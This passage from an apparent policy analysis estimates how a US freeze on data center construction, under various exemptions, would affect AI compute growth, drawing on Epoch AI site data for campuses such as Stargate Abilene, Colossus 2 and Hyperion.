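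The low and high figures for approved projects come from the two readings of Rystad's 16%, and the central figure is their midpoint. If every project with an application on file is exempt, the low figure is the capacity that already has its approvals under the generous reading, and the central figure is all the capacity that Rystad expects by 2030. The high figure of 300 GW assumes that every announced project has filed at least one application. The law would permit that much, but far less would open.

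| Exemption | Low | Central | High | AI only, central |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 GW | 0 GW | 0 GW | 0 GW |
| Each building that is substantially built | 15 GW | 23 GW | 29 GW | 14 GW |
| Each building with at least a foundation | 29 GW | 43 GW | 57 GW | 26 GW |
| The whole campus once work has begun anywhere on it | 57 GW | 71 GW | 86 GW | 43 GW |
| Every project with its approvals | 60 GW | 81 GW | 102 GW | 49 GW |
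| Every project with an application on file | 102 GW | 121 GW | 300 GW | 73 GW |

With a whole-campus exemption, the freeze's effect depends on how much capacity developers would otherwise add. BloombergNEF forecasts only about 54 GW by 2030, and the exemption could cover all of it. Under Rystad's forecast of 121 GW, the freeze would still stop or delay roughly 50 GW.

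## Which frontier AI campuses are partly built?

Frontier AI developers rely on a small number of very large campuses, many of which are only partly built. How much a freeze would set back each developer depends on how complete its buildings are when the freeze begins.

In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centers with 15.7 GW of IT power, or about 20.4 GW of facility power. The five largest have 28% of the IT power:

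- Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee (1,246 MW), which Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI shares with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor
- Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana (1,037 MW), which serves Anthropic
- Stargate Abilene in Texas (824 MW), where Oracle's chips serve OpenAI
- Meta's Prometheus in Ohio (676 MW)
- Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta in Georgia (636 MW)

Some of the 99 sites are abroad, including two in Malaysia, and a US freeze would not affect them.

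Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covers 45% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 78%. The list includes unfinished data centers only if construction has started and they have a significant chance of completion.

### How Epoch AI estimates capacity

Epoch AI's researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images, then look for cooling equipment outside the buildings. AI chips produce so much heat that most modern sites need rows of large fans on the roof or beside the walls. The researchers count the cooling units and estimate each one's capacity from its type, size and number of fans. They divide the total capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment to get IT power, then multiply that by about 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for others to get facility power.

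At a Google data center in Omaha, for example, seven cooling towers were visible with two 5.5-meter fans each, which suggested 210.5 MW of cooling capacity. The water flow in a permit document implied almost exactly the same capacity.

If Epoch AI knows how many chips a site has, it multiplies that number by the server power per chip and adds 14% for other computing equipment. This method is more reliable, but companies seldom publish chip counts. Air permits also help because they list backup generators, whose capacity often matches the site's peak load. Epoch AI's six sources for Abilene implied between 139 and 190 MW of facility power per building, and it settled on 147 MW.

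Epoch AI's power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, according to its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). For New Carlisle, that means roughly 740 to 1,450 MW, so it might be larger than Colossus 2. New Carlisle is also one of the harder sites to measure, since Amazon cools it with outside air, leaving no rows of fans to count. Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause much bigger errors. Epoch AI once calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin because it mistook the condensers for cooling towers. It noticed that 1.5 GW was implausible for a building of that size.

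The boundaries of a site can also be unclear. Epoch AI groups nearby buildings, usually those within 10 kilometers of each other, if they share an operator or an owner of the hardware. Meta's Prometheus campus began in 2017 as a conventional data center, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026). In April, Epoch AI removed five of Meta's older data centers from its estimate for the site, according to its *Changelog*. A freeze that exempted whole campuses would also have to define their boundaries, and Meta would have an incentive to choose the earliest start date and the widest boundary.

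### Eleven campuses

The table gives IT power in megawatts for eleven US campuses, based mostly on Epoch AI's page for each site. The construction stages come from satellite images taken between March and July, so developers have probably started some buildings the table lists as not begun. The last column includes only permits that Epoch AI or news reports describe as undecided. Developers may also lack other permits, especially for later buildings.

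| Campus | Chip owner / user | Running | Under construction | Later phases not begun | Expected completion | Missing permits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI / SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 285 | None known | Early 2027 | None known |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon / Anthropic | 1,037 | Up to 888 | Up to 888 | Early 2028 | Possibly an air permit filed in May |
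| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle / OpenAI | 824 | 0 | 0 | November 2026 | None known |
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft / probably Microsoft and OpenAI | 369 | 368 | 1,526 | Mid-2028 | None known |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta / Meta | 0 | 1,632 | Rest of a claimed 5 GW | January 2028 | None known |
| Stargate New Mexico (Project Jupiter) | Oracle / OpenAI | 0 | Most of 1,750 | The remainder | End of 2028 | Air permit for the power plant |
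| Stargate Shackelford, Texas | Oracle / OpenAI | 0 | 700 | 700 | August 2027 to November 2028 | None known |
| QTS Cedar Rapids, Iowa | Unknown | 0, or 448 if on schedule | 1,133, or 685 if on schedule | 0 | November 2027 | None known |
| Stargate Michigan | Oracle / OpenAI | 0 | First building | Rest of about 1,000 | Late 2028 | None known |
| Stargate Wisconsin | Oracle / OpenAI | 0 | Foundations, out of 902 | Unclear | Late 2028 | None known |
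| Stargate Milam, Texas | SoftBank / OpenAI | 0 | At least one building, out of 857 | Unclear | End of 2028 | None known |

Assuming the first phase at Cedar Rapids is late, these campuses have about 3.5 GW running and 11.7 GW still to come. Half of the capacity still to come is at five Stargate campuses where nothing runs yet, so a freeze with no exemptions would hurt OpenAI the most. The table doesn't include Google, but Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* projects that Google's Goodnight campus will have the most computing capacity of any site in October 2027.

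The seventh US Stargate site, in Lordstown, Ohio, will probably stay below 0.3 GW. In April it had some cleared land but no visible construction of a large data center, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, and the town has banned future ones. OpenAI also has planned projects that would not be exempt from a freeze under any test based on physical work. For example, Effingham County, Georgia, put off the site plan for OpenAI's 3.2 GW Project Camellia on election night, Cleanview reported.

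A freeze that judged each building separately could stop up to 3.1 GW at New Carlisle, Fairwater Wisconsin and Shackelford, plus some later buildings at the other Stargate sites. An exemption for whole campuses would protect all of it. Some of these cases are close:

- At New Carlisle, 888 MW depends on Buildings 19 to 32. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* describes their site in a June image as bare land with no foundations visible. But its estimate of their opening date relies on foundations that it says were visible in May. Under a foundation test, someone would have to visit the site.
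- At Fairwater Wisconsin, Building 3 had a concrete foundation in September 2025. By May 2026, Microsoft was regrading the area for a new design with nine buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*. Microsoft could argue that it began this phase in 2025, and the government could answer that it began a different building.
- At Hyperion, two buildings had finished roofs in April and others were close behind. Meta says the cluster will reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence that this will happen at the Louisiana site alone. A whole-campus exemption with no limit on power could cover several gigawatts that nobody has started.
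- At Shackelford, the layout of five of the ten buildings was visible in January, and by April three had steel frames, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*.

Cedar Rapids is the furthest built of the campuses in the table that have no confirmed capacity. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* reports that in May, three of the campus's seven buildings looked complete from outside, three more had most of their roofs, and the last had a foundation well under way. The campus would benefit from almost any exemption to the freeze.

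### Abilene, building by building

Abilene is nearly finished, so a freeze now would stop little there. A freeze a year earlier could have stopped most of it.

Crews began clearing land for the first two buildings in May 2024 and started putting up the buildings that September. The developer, Crusoe, announced in September 2025 that both were operational. This was the fastest construction that Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* had measured. Epoch AI at first agreed that both were probably running by then, but its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* now dates the start of operations at the second building to December 2025, because construction equipment was still next to it in September.

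Epoch AI also corrected its estimate for the next two buildings, which it had counted as running in April 2026. After Oracle posted that only 200 MW was operational, Epoch AI moved their estimated opening to late May. On September 10, an Oracle executive told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW. Epoch AI estimates that the last two opened around November 1, based on how long an earlier building took to open from a similar stage. Oracle gave no date for them, so only 618 of the 824 MW is confirmed.

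On September 26, 2025, when a satellite photographed the Abilene campus, one building was running, another was almost complete, a third was getting its chillers and a fourth had a roof. If a freeze on physical work had begun that day with no exemptions, the campus would have stayed at 103 MW. Exempting roofed buildings would have allowed at least 412 MW, and exempting the whole campus would have allowed all 824 MW.

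Crusoe ordered ten gas turbines for the power plant and began clearing land for them in December 2024, a month before it applied for their air permit, according to Cleanview. If Texas had frozen air permits that winter, the first two buildings could still have opened, because Abilene already had a grid substation large enough for them.

OpenAI had planned to expand the site to 2.1 GW of facility power but decided to put the added capacity elsewhere. Microsoft then partnered with Crusoe on the adjacent 900 MW site. That project would count as a later phase of the existing campus if a freeze grouped buildings by developer, but as a new campus if it grouped them by user.

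### How long the campuses take

The median time from first visible work to 1 GW of facility power is 2 to 2.5 years so far, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam*. Epoch AI's site timelines imply about 29 months for Abilene and 25 for New Carlisle. Colossus 2 took less than 16 months, according to the dates in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, but SpaceXAI started with an existing building and put gas turbines across the state line in Mississippi, possibly to get approval sooner. Fairwater Wisconsin is much slower. Microsoft began clearing land in July 2023, and Epoch AI expects only 737 MW of IT power there by February 2027.

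Later phases can still take about two years at an existing campus. Epoch AI allows 22 months for the next 14 buildings at New Carlisle, as long as the first 16 took from a similar stage. It allows two years for the last nine buildings at Fairwater Wisconsin.

If an exemption required developers to finish within a year of early December 2026, only about 2.2 GW of the 11.7 GW would open in time, assuming every site kept to Epoch AI's dates. Hyperion's 1.6 GW would miss the deadline by a month. A two-year deadline would protect about 7.2 GW. Epoch AI expects the other 4.5 GW, at the Stargate campuses in New Mexico, Michigan, Wisconsin and Milam County, to open in the last quarter of 2028, so some of it could miss the two-year deadline by weeks.

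The actual dates will probably be later. TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* reported that Abilene's last six buildings were due in mid-2026. By Epoch AI's dates, two of them opened on time, but the final two were about four months late. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* projected 3.3 GW at the Wisconsin site by late 2027. Epoch AI now expects perhaps 2.7 GW, including overhead, in May 2028.

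A developer's date for a building can also be the date it hands the building to the tenant, not the date computers start running. Vantage promised to hand over the first Shackelford building in late 2026, but Epoch AI expects computers to run there in August 2027. A deadline has to specify whether it means handover or operation.

### Project Jupiter and its power plant

At Project Jupiter in New Mexico, the buildings are well under way but the power plant lacks a permit.

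OpenAI's Stargate campus in New Mexico will have four large buildings. Oracle is to lease them for 18 years, and OpenAI will be the final customer, according to Cleanview. Construction began in the fall of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, builders were working on the foundations of two buildings by February 2026 and had moved on to the structures by June. Epoch AI expects the campus to have 1,750 MW of IT power at the end of 2028 and to cost $66 billion, including chips.

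The campus is to get all its electricity from about 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which turn natural gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it. At Epoch AI's usual ratio of 1.4, the campus would need all of that capacity at peak load. The developers have no public plan to connect to the grid.

The fuel cells need an air permit from the New Mexico Environment Department. They would emit more greenhouse gases each year than Albuquerque and Las Cruces combined, according to KANW's *NM Environment Department schedules October hearing for Project Jupiter air quality permit* (2026). The department had until November 23 to decide, but in August the state supreme court paused the case. New Energy Economy, an environmental group, had argued that a hearing was premature because the gas pipeline had not cleared its own approvals. The developer asked the court to let lawyers at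 least file their documents, warning that the deadline might otherwise become impossible to meet, but the court refused, according to KANW's *New Mexico’s top court denies Project Jupiter request* (2026).

On September 17 the court rejected the group's petition and lifted the pause without explanation. By then the hearing officer had recused himself after opponents accused him of bias, and the department had not replaced him, according to KRWG's *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (2026). As late as October 30, neither the department nor a hearing officer would make an official decision on the timeline, which Searchlight New Mexico's *Tensions increase over tight timeline for Project Jupiter's air quality permit* (2026) called unrealistic. The permit was still pending in early November.

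KSFR's *Haaland defends position on data centers* (2026) reports that construction continued throughout. Mariel Nanasi, who runs New Energy Economy, complained that the developer "chose to pursue construction while critical governmental approvals remained unresolved." When others called for more time, the developer's lawyer replied that the application had been pending for months. Both points are fair, but the developer is taking the larger risk, because it could finish all four buildings and have no way to run them if the state refuses the permit.

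The fuel cells also need gas. In July the state land commissioner refused, for the second time, to let the developer build part of the pipeline on state land. The developer might find a route over private land, but that could add months.

Governor-elect Haaland's promised pause might not apply to Jupiter's buildings, but she has written that the project would "not exist" with her as governor. If the decision on its air permit slips into January, she will control the department that makes it. A freeze on approvals could therefore stop all 1,750 MW, although most of the campus is under construction. A freeze on physical work that exempted buildings already begun would let work on them continue, but the developer would still need its air permit.

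Other campuses that plan to use on-site gas have the same weakness, including at least three of the seven Stargate sites. Cleanview counts 56 GW of planned capacity with on-site gas in states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause, including 45 GW in Texas.

### Loans and leases by phase

Developers often finance a large campus one building or phase at a time, through a separate company for each. The lender pays out each loan as work on that phase reaches agreed milestones. The tenant usually starts paying rent once the landlord delivers the building, and that rent repays the loan.

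Several companies can depend on the same building. At Abilene, Lancium owns the land, Crusoe built the eight buildings and leases them to Oracle, and Oracle runs the capacity for OpenAI, according to Baxtel's *OpenAI*. Meta sold most of Hyperion to outside investors. TensorFeed's *AI infrastructure* describes a $27 billion joint venture in which the investment firm Blue Owl holds 80% and Meta 20%.

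Tax breaks can also be tied to phases. Baxtel's *QTS* reports that Cedar Rapids agreed to refund 70% of the additional property tax from each QTS phase for 20 years. QTS had to start the first phase within three years of the agreement and the second within three years of finishing the first. A long freeze could make a developer with such a deal miss the start date for a later phase and lose that phase's refund. QTS has already started its second phase, so it probably won't lose that refund.

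If a freeze stops a later phase, the earlier one can usually survive, because its tenant still pays rent and its separate loan depends only on that rent. At Fairwater Wisconsin, Microsoft paused work on the second phase in January 2025 and still opened the first building in April 2026. The original buildings at Abilene also opened after OpenAI decided not to expand there. Both cases are imperfect tests, because Microsoft can pay for much of its own construction, and Crusoe quickly found another customer for the Abilene expansion, who could not have built during a freeze.

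The danger is greater if the phases share contracts. A lender may have made one loan for the whole campus, or included a cross-default clause, which lets it demand repayment of one loan when the borrower defaults on another. A tenant that needs a gigawatt in one place might also have the right to end its lease if the landlord delivers only half. Loan and lease terms are mostly private, so it is hard to know how common such clauses are.

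Shared electricity may be the most expensive problem. Suppose the developer of the earlier eight-building campus has signed a power contract for all eight buildings, and a freeze stops the last four. Those four would have used about 780 MW of facility power. At Virginia's maximum of $1.5 million per megawatt, their share of the collateral is about $1.2 billion. If the utility could keep all of it, the developer would lose the equivalent of about 14% of the cost of the four exempt buildings, excluding chips. That would badly hurt a small developer, but a company like Microsoft could absorb the loss.

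The developer could limit this risk by negotiating a right to reduce the contracted power if a new law stops construction. Lawmakers could also require utilities to release developers from the share of the contract meant for buildings the freeze has stopped, though other customers might then have to pay for unused power lines.

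## How many years of compute growth could the pipeline supply?

If a freeze began in early December 2026 and exempted every campus where work had begun, developers could keep US AI computing capacity growing at close to its recent rate for roughly two years. If they could finish only the buildings already substantially built, they could sustain that rate for less than a year. If all work had to stop, growth would slow at once, though owners might still install better chips in their existing buildings.

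### Three dates

A freeze affects compute on three separate dates:

- Capacity first falls below what developers would have built without the freeze.
- Exempt capacity runs out, because the last exempt building has opened.
- Compute stops growing.

The date when a freeze first affects capacity depends on whether it exempts work already under way. If it does, the first building it prevents is one that a developer would have started the next day. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, according to Sims in *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 are facing delays*, so a freeze that began in early December 2026 would have no visible effect on capacity until some time between December 2027 and June 2028. Exempting whole campuses would delay the effect further, because the freeze would then stop only entirely new sites, and even the fastest large projects take most of two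 years to go from empty land to operation.

If all work stops, capacity falls short almost immediately. Epoch AI projected in June that Google would add about 120,000 H100-equivalents at its New Albany site on December 18 and switch on its first 93,000 at Cedar Rapids on December 31. A total halt in early December would prevent both additions if they were on schedule.

The second date usually comes after the first. In early 2028, exempt buildings would still be opening, but the freeze would already have kept some others from opening. The third date depends mostly on whether owners may replace old chips. If they may, compute can keep growing for as long as chips improve, even with no new buildings.

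### A formula for the second date

A simple formula estimates how many years exempt capacity could sustain a given rate of compute growth:

T = ln(1 + G/P) / ln(g/e)

- P is the power capacity of the AI data centers operating when the freeze begins.
- G is the exempt capacity that has not opened yet.
- g is the yearly growth in compute, so 2.5 means that compute grows 2.5-fold a year.
- e is the yearly gain in compute per watt, so 1.4 means 40% more computing from the same power.

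If compute grows g-fold each year and computing per watt grows e-fold, power has to grow by a factor of g/e each year. After t years, developers need P × (g/e)^t, where P is the power they have when the freeze begins. The freeze limits them to P + G, where G is the power the pipeline adds. The pipeline can therefore supply T years of growth, where P × (g/e)^T = P + G.

For example, if exempt capacity is twice operating capacity, total power can triple. Tripling takes 1.3 years if power needs grow 2.3-fold a year, and 2.3 years if they grow 1.6-fold.

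The formula works only if g is greater than e. If compute grew 40% a year and chips improved 40% a year, developers would need no additional power, and a construction freeze would never limit them.

The formula also assumes that the US share of the world's AI compute and the frontier developers' share of US compute stay the same. It leaves out two ways around a freeze: building data centers abroad and shifting existing compute to training.

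### Which growth rate to use

Published growth rates for AI compute range from about twofold to fivefold a year because they measure different things:

| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity of the largest single site | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| IT power of the largest single site | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| AI computing capacity sold each quarter, worldwide | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
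| OpenAI's total compute | 2.2-fold | 10 to 11 months |
| Compute used in the largest training runs | 5-fold | 5 months |

The first measure covers only the record holder at any time. Epoch AI fitted it to ten observations since August 2024. When its researchers randomly varied the data to reflect uncertainty in the observations, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold. The record can also rise because a developer concentrates chips in one place, even if the total stays the same.

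The second measure, from Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, also puts the improvement in hardware efficiency at roughly 40% a year. The two records fit that figure well, since 3.3 divided by 2.3 is about 1.4. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) implies slower progress in an earlier period. The performance of leading systems doubled every nine months while their power needs doubled every year, so compute per watt rose by only about 25% a year.

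The third measure fits the formula best because it covers all AI chips. Epoch AI reports that quarterly additions to capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity can grow at a different rate, but the two rates converge if additions grow steadily for several years. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists a 2.6-fold increase in compute capacity over one year, which suggests that the rates are already close.

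The OpenAI figure is estimated from the company's spending, which rose from around $6 billion in mid-2024 to roughly $13 billion a year later. The training-run figure fits the formula poorly because a developer can train a larger model without new construction, by using more of its existing compute for one run.

A reasonable central case is therefore g = 2.5 and e = 1.4, which means that power needs grow about 1.8-fold a year.

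### Matching operating and exempt power

P and G must cover the same country and kind of data center, and use the same unit of power. The estimates of exempt AI capacity are in facility power, so P should be the facility power of US AI data centers.

There is no good direct count. Epoch AI estimated worldwide AI power at about 30 GW at the end of 2025. The chips covered by its *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw over 10 GW by themselves. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to include servers, networking, cooling and power distribution, which gives facility power, the same unit as G.

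The worldwide total has grown since then. The sites that Epoch AI tracked in late November have about 20.4 GW of facility power and an estimated 45% of the world's AI compute. If they have the same share of AI power, the worldwide total is about 45 GW, though it could be anywhere from 26 to 68 GW because the 45% is uncertain. Epoch AI says a large share of AI power demand is in the US. If that means a little over half, P is about 25 GW.

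The 25 GW estimate is well above the 9 to 16 GW implied by AI's share of the electricity that US data centers use. The lower estimate is hard to reconcile with the tracked sites, which are mostly in the US and cover less than half of the world's estimated compute. But the 25 GW estimate is rough, and anything from 16 to 35 GW is plausible.

With P at 25 GW and compute per watt rising 40% a year, exempt power lasts this many years:

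| Exemption | Exempt AI capacity | Compute grows 2.2-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 GW | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Each building that is substantially built | 14 GW | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Each building with at least a foundation | 26 GW | 1.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| The whole campus once work has begun | 43 GW | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Every project with its approvals | 49 GW | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
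| Every project with an application on file | 73 GW | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.6 |

In the central case, exempting whole campuses rather than only buildings with foundations would allow about half a year more growth. Because growth compounds, the time an exemption adds rises less than proportionally with the capacity it covers. Doubling exempt capacity from 43 to 86 GW would make it last only ten months longer.

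The next table changes one input at a time, starting from the central estimate for whole campuses.

| Change | Years of supply |
|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| Operating AI power is 16 GW | 2.3 |
| Operating AI power is 35 GW | 1.4 |
| AI's share of exempt capacity is 45% instead of 60% | 1.4 |
| AI's share is 75% | 2.0 |
| Compute per watt rises 25% a year | 1.4 |
| Compute per watt rises 60% a year (hypothetical) | 2.2 |

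No single change moves the result by much more than half a year, though several errors in the same direction could.

A different count of the pipeline gives a similar answer for approved projects. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie found 331 GW of planned US capacity, according to Data Centre & Network News' *US data centre pipeline growth slows in Q1*. The 53% of projects that had passed the permitting stage were mostly smaller ones and made up only 32% of capacity, or about 106 GW. If 60% of that went to AI, the resulting 64 GW would supply 2.2 years of compute growth.

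The same source counts 195 GW of capacity with signed construction or electricity supply agreements. A loosely written exemption based on contracts might cover all of it, in which case the formula gives 3.0 years of compute growth. Developers would be very unlikely to build it all in that time.

Mismatched inputs can cause larger errors than any of the uncertainties above. Comparing exempt US capacity with operating AI power worldwide cuts the central result from 1.7 years to 1.2. Counting exempt data centers of every kind, but only AI data centers in P, raises it to 2.3. Using an old figure for P causes an even larger error. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reported an estimate that US AI capacity was around 5 GW and could reach more than 50 GW by 2030. Dividing today's exempt capacity by 5 GW gives almost four years of supply. The 25 GW now operating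 and the 43 GW on exempt campuses would together exceed the 50 GW in the 2030 estimate.

### Exempt power cannot arrive before it is built

The formula assumes that every exempt building opens when developers need it. To keep up 2.5-fold growth, they would need about 20 GW of additional AI power in the first year and another 35 GW in the second. The buildings are scheduled to open somewhat more slowly than that.

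Goldman Sachs expects developers to add 26 GW in 2027 and 52 GW in 2028. If 60% of that is for AI, operating AI power would rise from 25 GW to about 41 GW at the end of 2027 and 72 GW at the end of 2028. The trend would require about 45 GW and 80 GW, so growth in power would fall slightly behind it even without a freeze.

A freeze that exempts buildings where work has begun would have almost no effect on the capacity opening in 2027, because nearly all of it is already under way. Work has not begun on roughly half of the capacity due in 2028, so AI power would reach about 56 GW at the end of that year instead of 72 GW. After that, no exempt buildings would be left to open.

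On this schedule, the first shortfall appears in 2028 and exempt capacity runs out around the end of that year. The 31 GW of exempt AI power would last 1.4 years at the trend rate, but it takes about two years to come online. Exempt capacity can therefore run out later even when T is low, because slow construction spreads it over a longer period, during which compute grows more slowly than the trend.

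Under a whole-campus exemption, developers could also start new buildings on existing sites, and most of the missing 2028 capacity might still open. The 43 GW would then last until roughly November 2028. This assumes developers can shift their plans to campuses with spare land and enough power, which will not always be possible.

Most of the capacity still to come at the largest frontier campuses is due in 2028, so compute could grow slowly in 2027 for developers who depend on these sites, with or without a freeze.

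Epoch AI expects no data center to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. Google's Goodnight campus is then due to reach 2.0 million in October 2027, QTS Cedar Rapids 3.5 million in November, and Meta's Hyperion 3.7 million in January 2028.

Work on all three began long ago. A freeze that exempted work under way would probably leave the record on its current path until early 2028, while a freeze on all work would leave Colossus 2 as the largest US site, or close to it.

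### New chips in old buildings

After exempt power runs out, compute can still grow if owners replace old chips with more efficient ones. The Sanders bill might forbid this, depending on how a court reads "upgrading".

How much compute could be gained by replacing older chips depends on the age of the installed chips, most of which are recent. If compute has grown 2.5-fold a year for several years and new chips do 40% more computing per watt each year, installed chips average about 63% as much computing per watt as the newest ones. Replacing every older chip with the newest kind would therefore increase compute by a factor of about 1.6 with no additional power.

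The table shows how much US AI compute could grow in three years under each exemption. It assumes that exempt buildings open as fast as the trend requires. The right-hand column is an upper limit, because it assumes that every chip in every building is the newest kind at the end of the third year. Without a freeze, the trend would multiply compute by about 16.

| Exemption | No chip replacement | All chips replaced |
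|---|---|---|
| None | No growth | 4.3-fold |
| Each building that is substantially built | 2.0-fold | 6.8-fold |
| Each building with at least a foundation | 3.1-fold | 8.8-fold |
| The whole campus once work has begun | 4.9-fold | 11.8-fold |

Allowing chip replacement could matter about as much as exempting construction. A freeze that stopped all construction but allowed unlimited chip replacement would permit up to 4.3-fold growth in compute, nearly as much as a freeze that exempted whole campuses but banned replacement.

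Replacing the computing hardware in the 25 GW of data centers that operate today would be expensive but possible. It would cost about $580 billion, at Epoch AI's figure of $30 billion of hardware per gigawatt of server power. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend over $650 billion on AI capacity in 2026, according to Zhou in *US AI expansion hit by power shortages*. A freeze would also leave these companies with chips they had ordered for buildings they could no longer finish, so they would have both the money and the chips to replace older hardware early.

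If owners instead waited until each chip was four years old before replacing it, total compute would grow by only about 11% in the first year after exempt capacity ran out, because chips reaching that age would occupy only about 9% of the power capacity. Growth would then rise to about 25% in the second year, 50% in the third and 84% in the fourth, as the many chips installed just before the freeze took effect came up for replacement. Over the four years, growth would average 40% a year, the same rate at which chips improve.

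Older data centers cannot always take new server racks. The International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that AI data centers will soon concentrate the peak demand of 65 households in the space of a household refrigerator. Each server rack will give off as much heat as 30 natural gas boilers. The newest designs also distribute power as high-voltage direct current. Installing such racks in an air-cooled hall from 2023 would require new cooling and electrical equipment, and perhaps stronger floors. A freeze on physical work could stop those changes even if it allowed new chips. Owners of many older halls might then have to leave some space empty or install less dense servers.

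However, peak computing capacity may understate the benefit of replacing old chips. Epoch AI found that capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold. If newer chips are responsible for much of that difference, replacing old ones would increase useful work by more than the figures in the table imply.

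The date when compute stops growing depends on what the freeze covers. If it stops all construction and all chip replacement, compute stops growing as soon as the freeze begins. If it exempts buildings already begun but bans chip replacement, growth ends around the end of 2028. If it allows replacement, compute keeps growing as long as chips keep improving, though growth eventually slows from about 150% a year to about 40%.

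### What a Texas pause would delay

The freezes most likely in 2027 would have a much smaller effect than the national ones considered so far. Rystad Energy has modeled the moratorium that Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised. If it lasts from January 19 until new rules take effect in September 2027, about 3 GW would be delayed by three months or more. About 1 GW would be delayed nationwide without any new pause in Texas, so the pause accounts for roughly 2 GW.

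Rystad Energy assumes that agencies issue approvals about two months after a pause ends. If they took six to eight months, the delayed capacity would rise to about 7 GW.

If the pauses lasted another year, developers would have to push back more than 10 GW. Installed US capacity at the end of 2029 would then be about 170 GW instead of 177 GW. Rystad Energy expects developers to add 49 GW over 2029 and 2030, so the 7 GW shortfall equals three to four months of construction. Rystad also expects most of the delayed capacity to be online by the end of 2030.

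These numbers are small because most of the Texas capacity that developers are likely to finish soon is already past the stage a pause would affect. Zeitlin reports in *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* that the research firm Modo Energy counts about 25 GW under construction in the state and another 4.6 GW with permits. For a further 90 GW, developers have only announced projects or submitted grid studies. Brandt Vermillion of Modo Energy said the outlook would change "a ton" if Hinojosa tried to stop projects already under construction.

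Rystad Energy's estimate depends on its own forecast of which projects are real. That forecast gives little or no weight to speculative projects, so a pause that stops many of them hardly changes the estimate. If more of the 90 GW turned out to be serious, the delay would be larger. The estimate covers all data centers, and AI might account for about 2 GW of the 3 GW.

Slow construction already pushes roughly 24 GW of capacity past its planned year, nearly a third of what Rystad Energy expects for 2027 and 2028. That is eight times as much as the promised pause would delay.

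### Growth might slow without a freeze

All of these results compare a freeze with continued rapid growth. If growth slows for other reasons, exempt capacity will last longer, and the freeze will make less difference.

Epoch AI has argued that compute growth is likely to slow because larger projects take longer. Investors don't know whether spending a thousand times more on compute would pay off, so they will expand in steps and wait for the AI products from each step to earn money before committing to the next. Larger steps take longer to complete, so investors also wait longer for that evidence.

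Epoch AI estimates these lead times for different levels of investment:

| What a developer has to do | Investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Close to zero |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data center | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
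| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute when Epoch AI wrote its analysis. If the trend at that time continued, OpenAI would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay it to around 2035.

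At 2.5-fold annual growth, compute increases tenfold in about two and a half years. If a tenfold increase took three and a half years instead, compute would grow only about 1.9-fold a year. The 43 GW on exempt campuses would then last 3.1 years rather than 1.7, and the 26 GW in buildings with foundations 2.2 years rather than 1.2. This is a simple reading of the argument, and Epoch AI's own projection for OpenAI implies a sharper slowdown.

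Epoch AI also gives reasons why the effect might be smaller. Builders completed Colossus 1 in 122 days, developers can apply for permits before they have funding, and investors might learn to judge AI systems without waiting for revenue. Epoch AI considers it plausible that each tenfold increase adds only four months. In that case, the whole-campus exemption would last about 2.1 years.

The data so far show little sign of the slowdown. Newly sold capacity still grows about 2.5-fold a year, and Epoch AI describes the evidence for further deceleration as not statistically significant. Any apparent deceleration may also reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's supply has not slowed. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, Google's own AI chips, doubled in computing capacity between the second and third quarters of 2026.

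Investors have also committed more money, and sooner, than the lead-time argument implies. But it is mainly about projects larger than today's, so two more years of data would be a better test.

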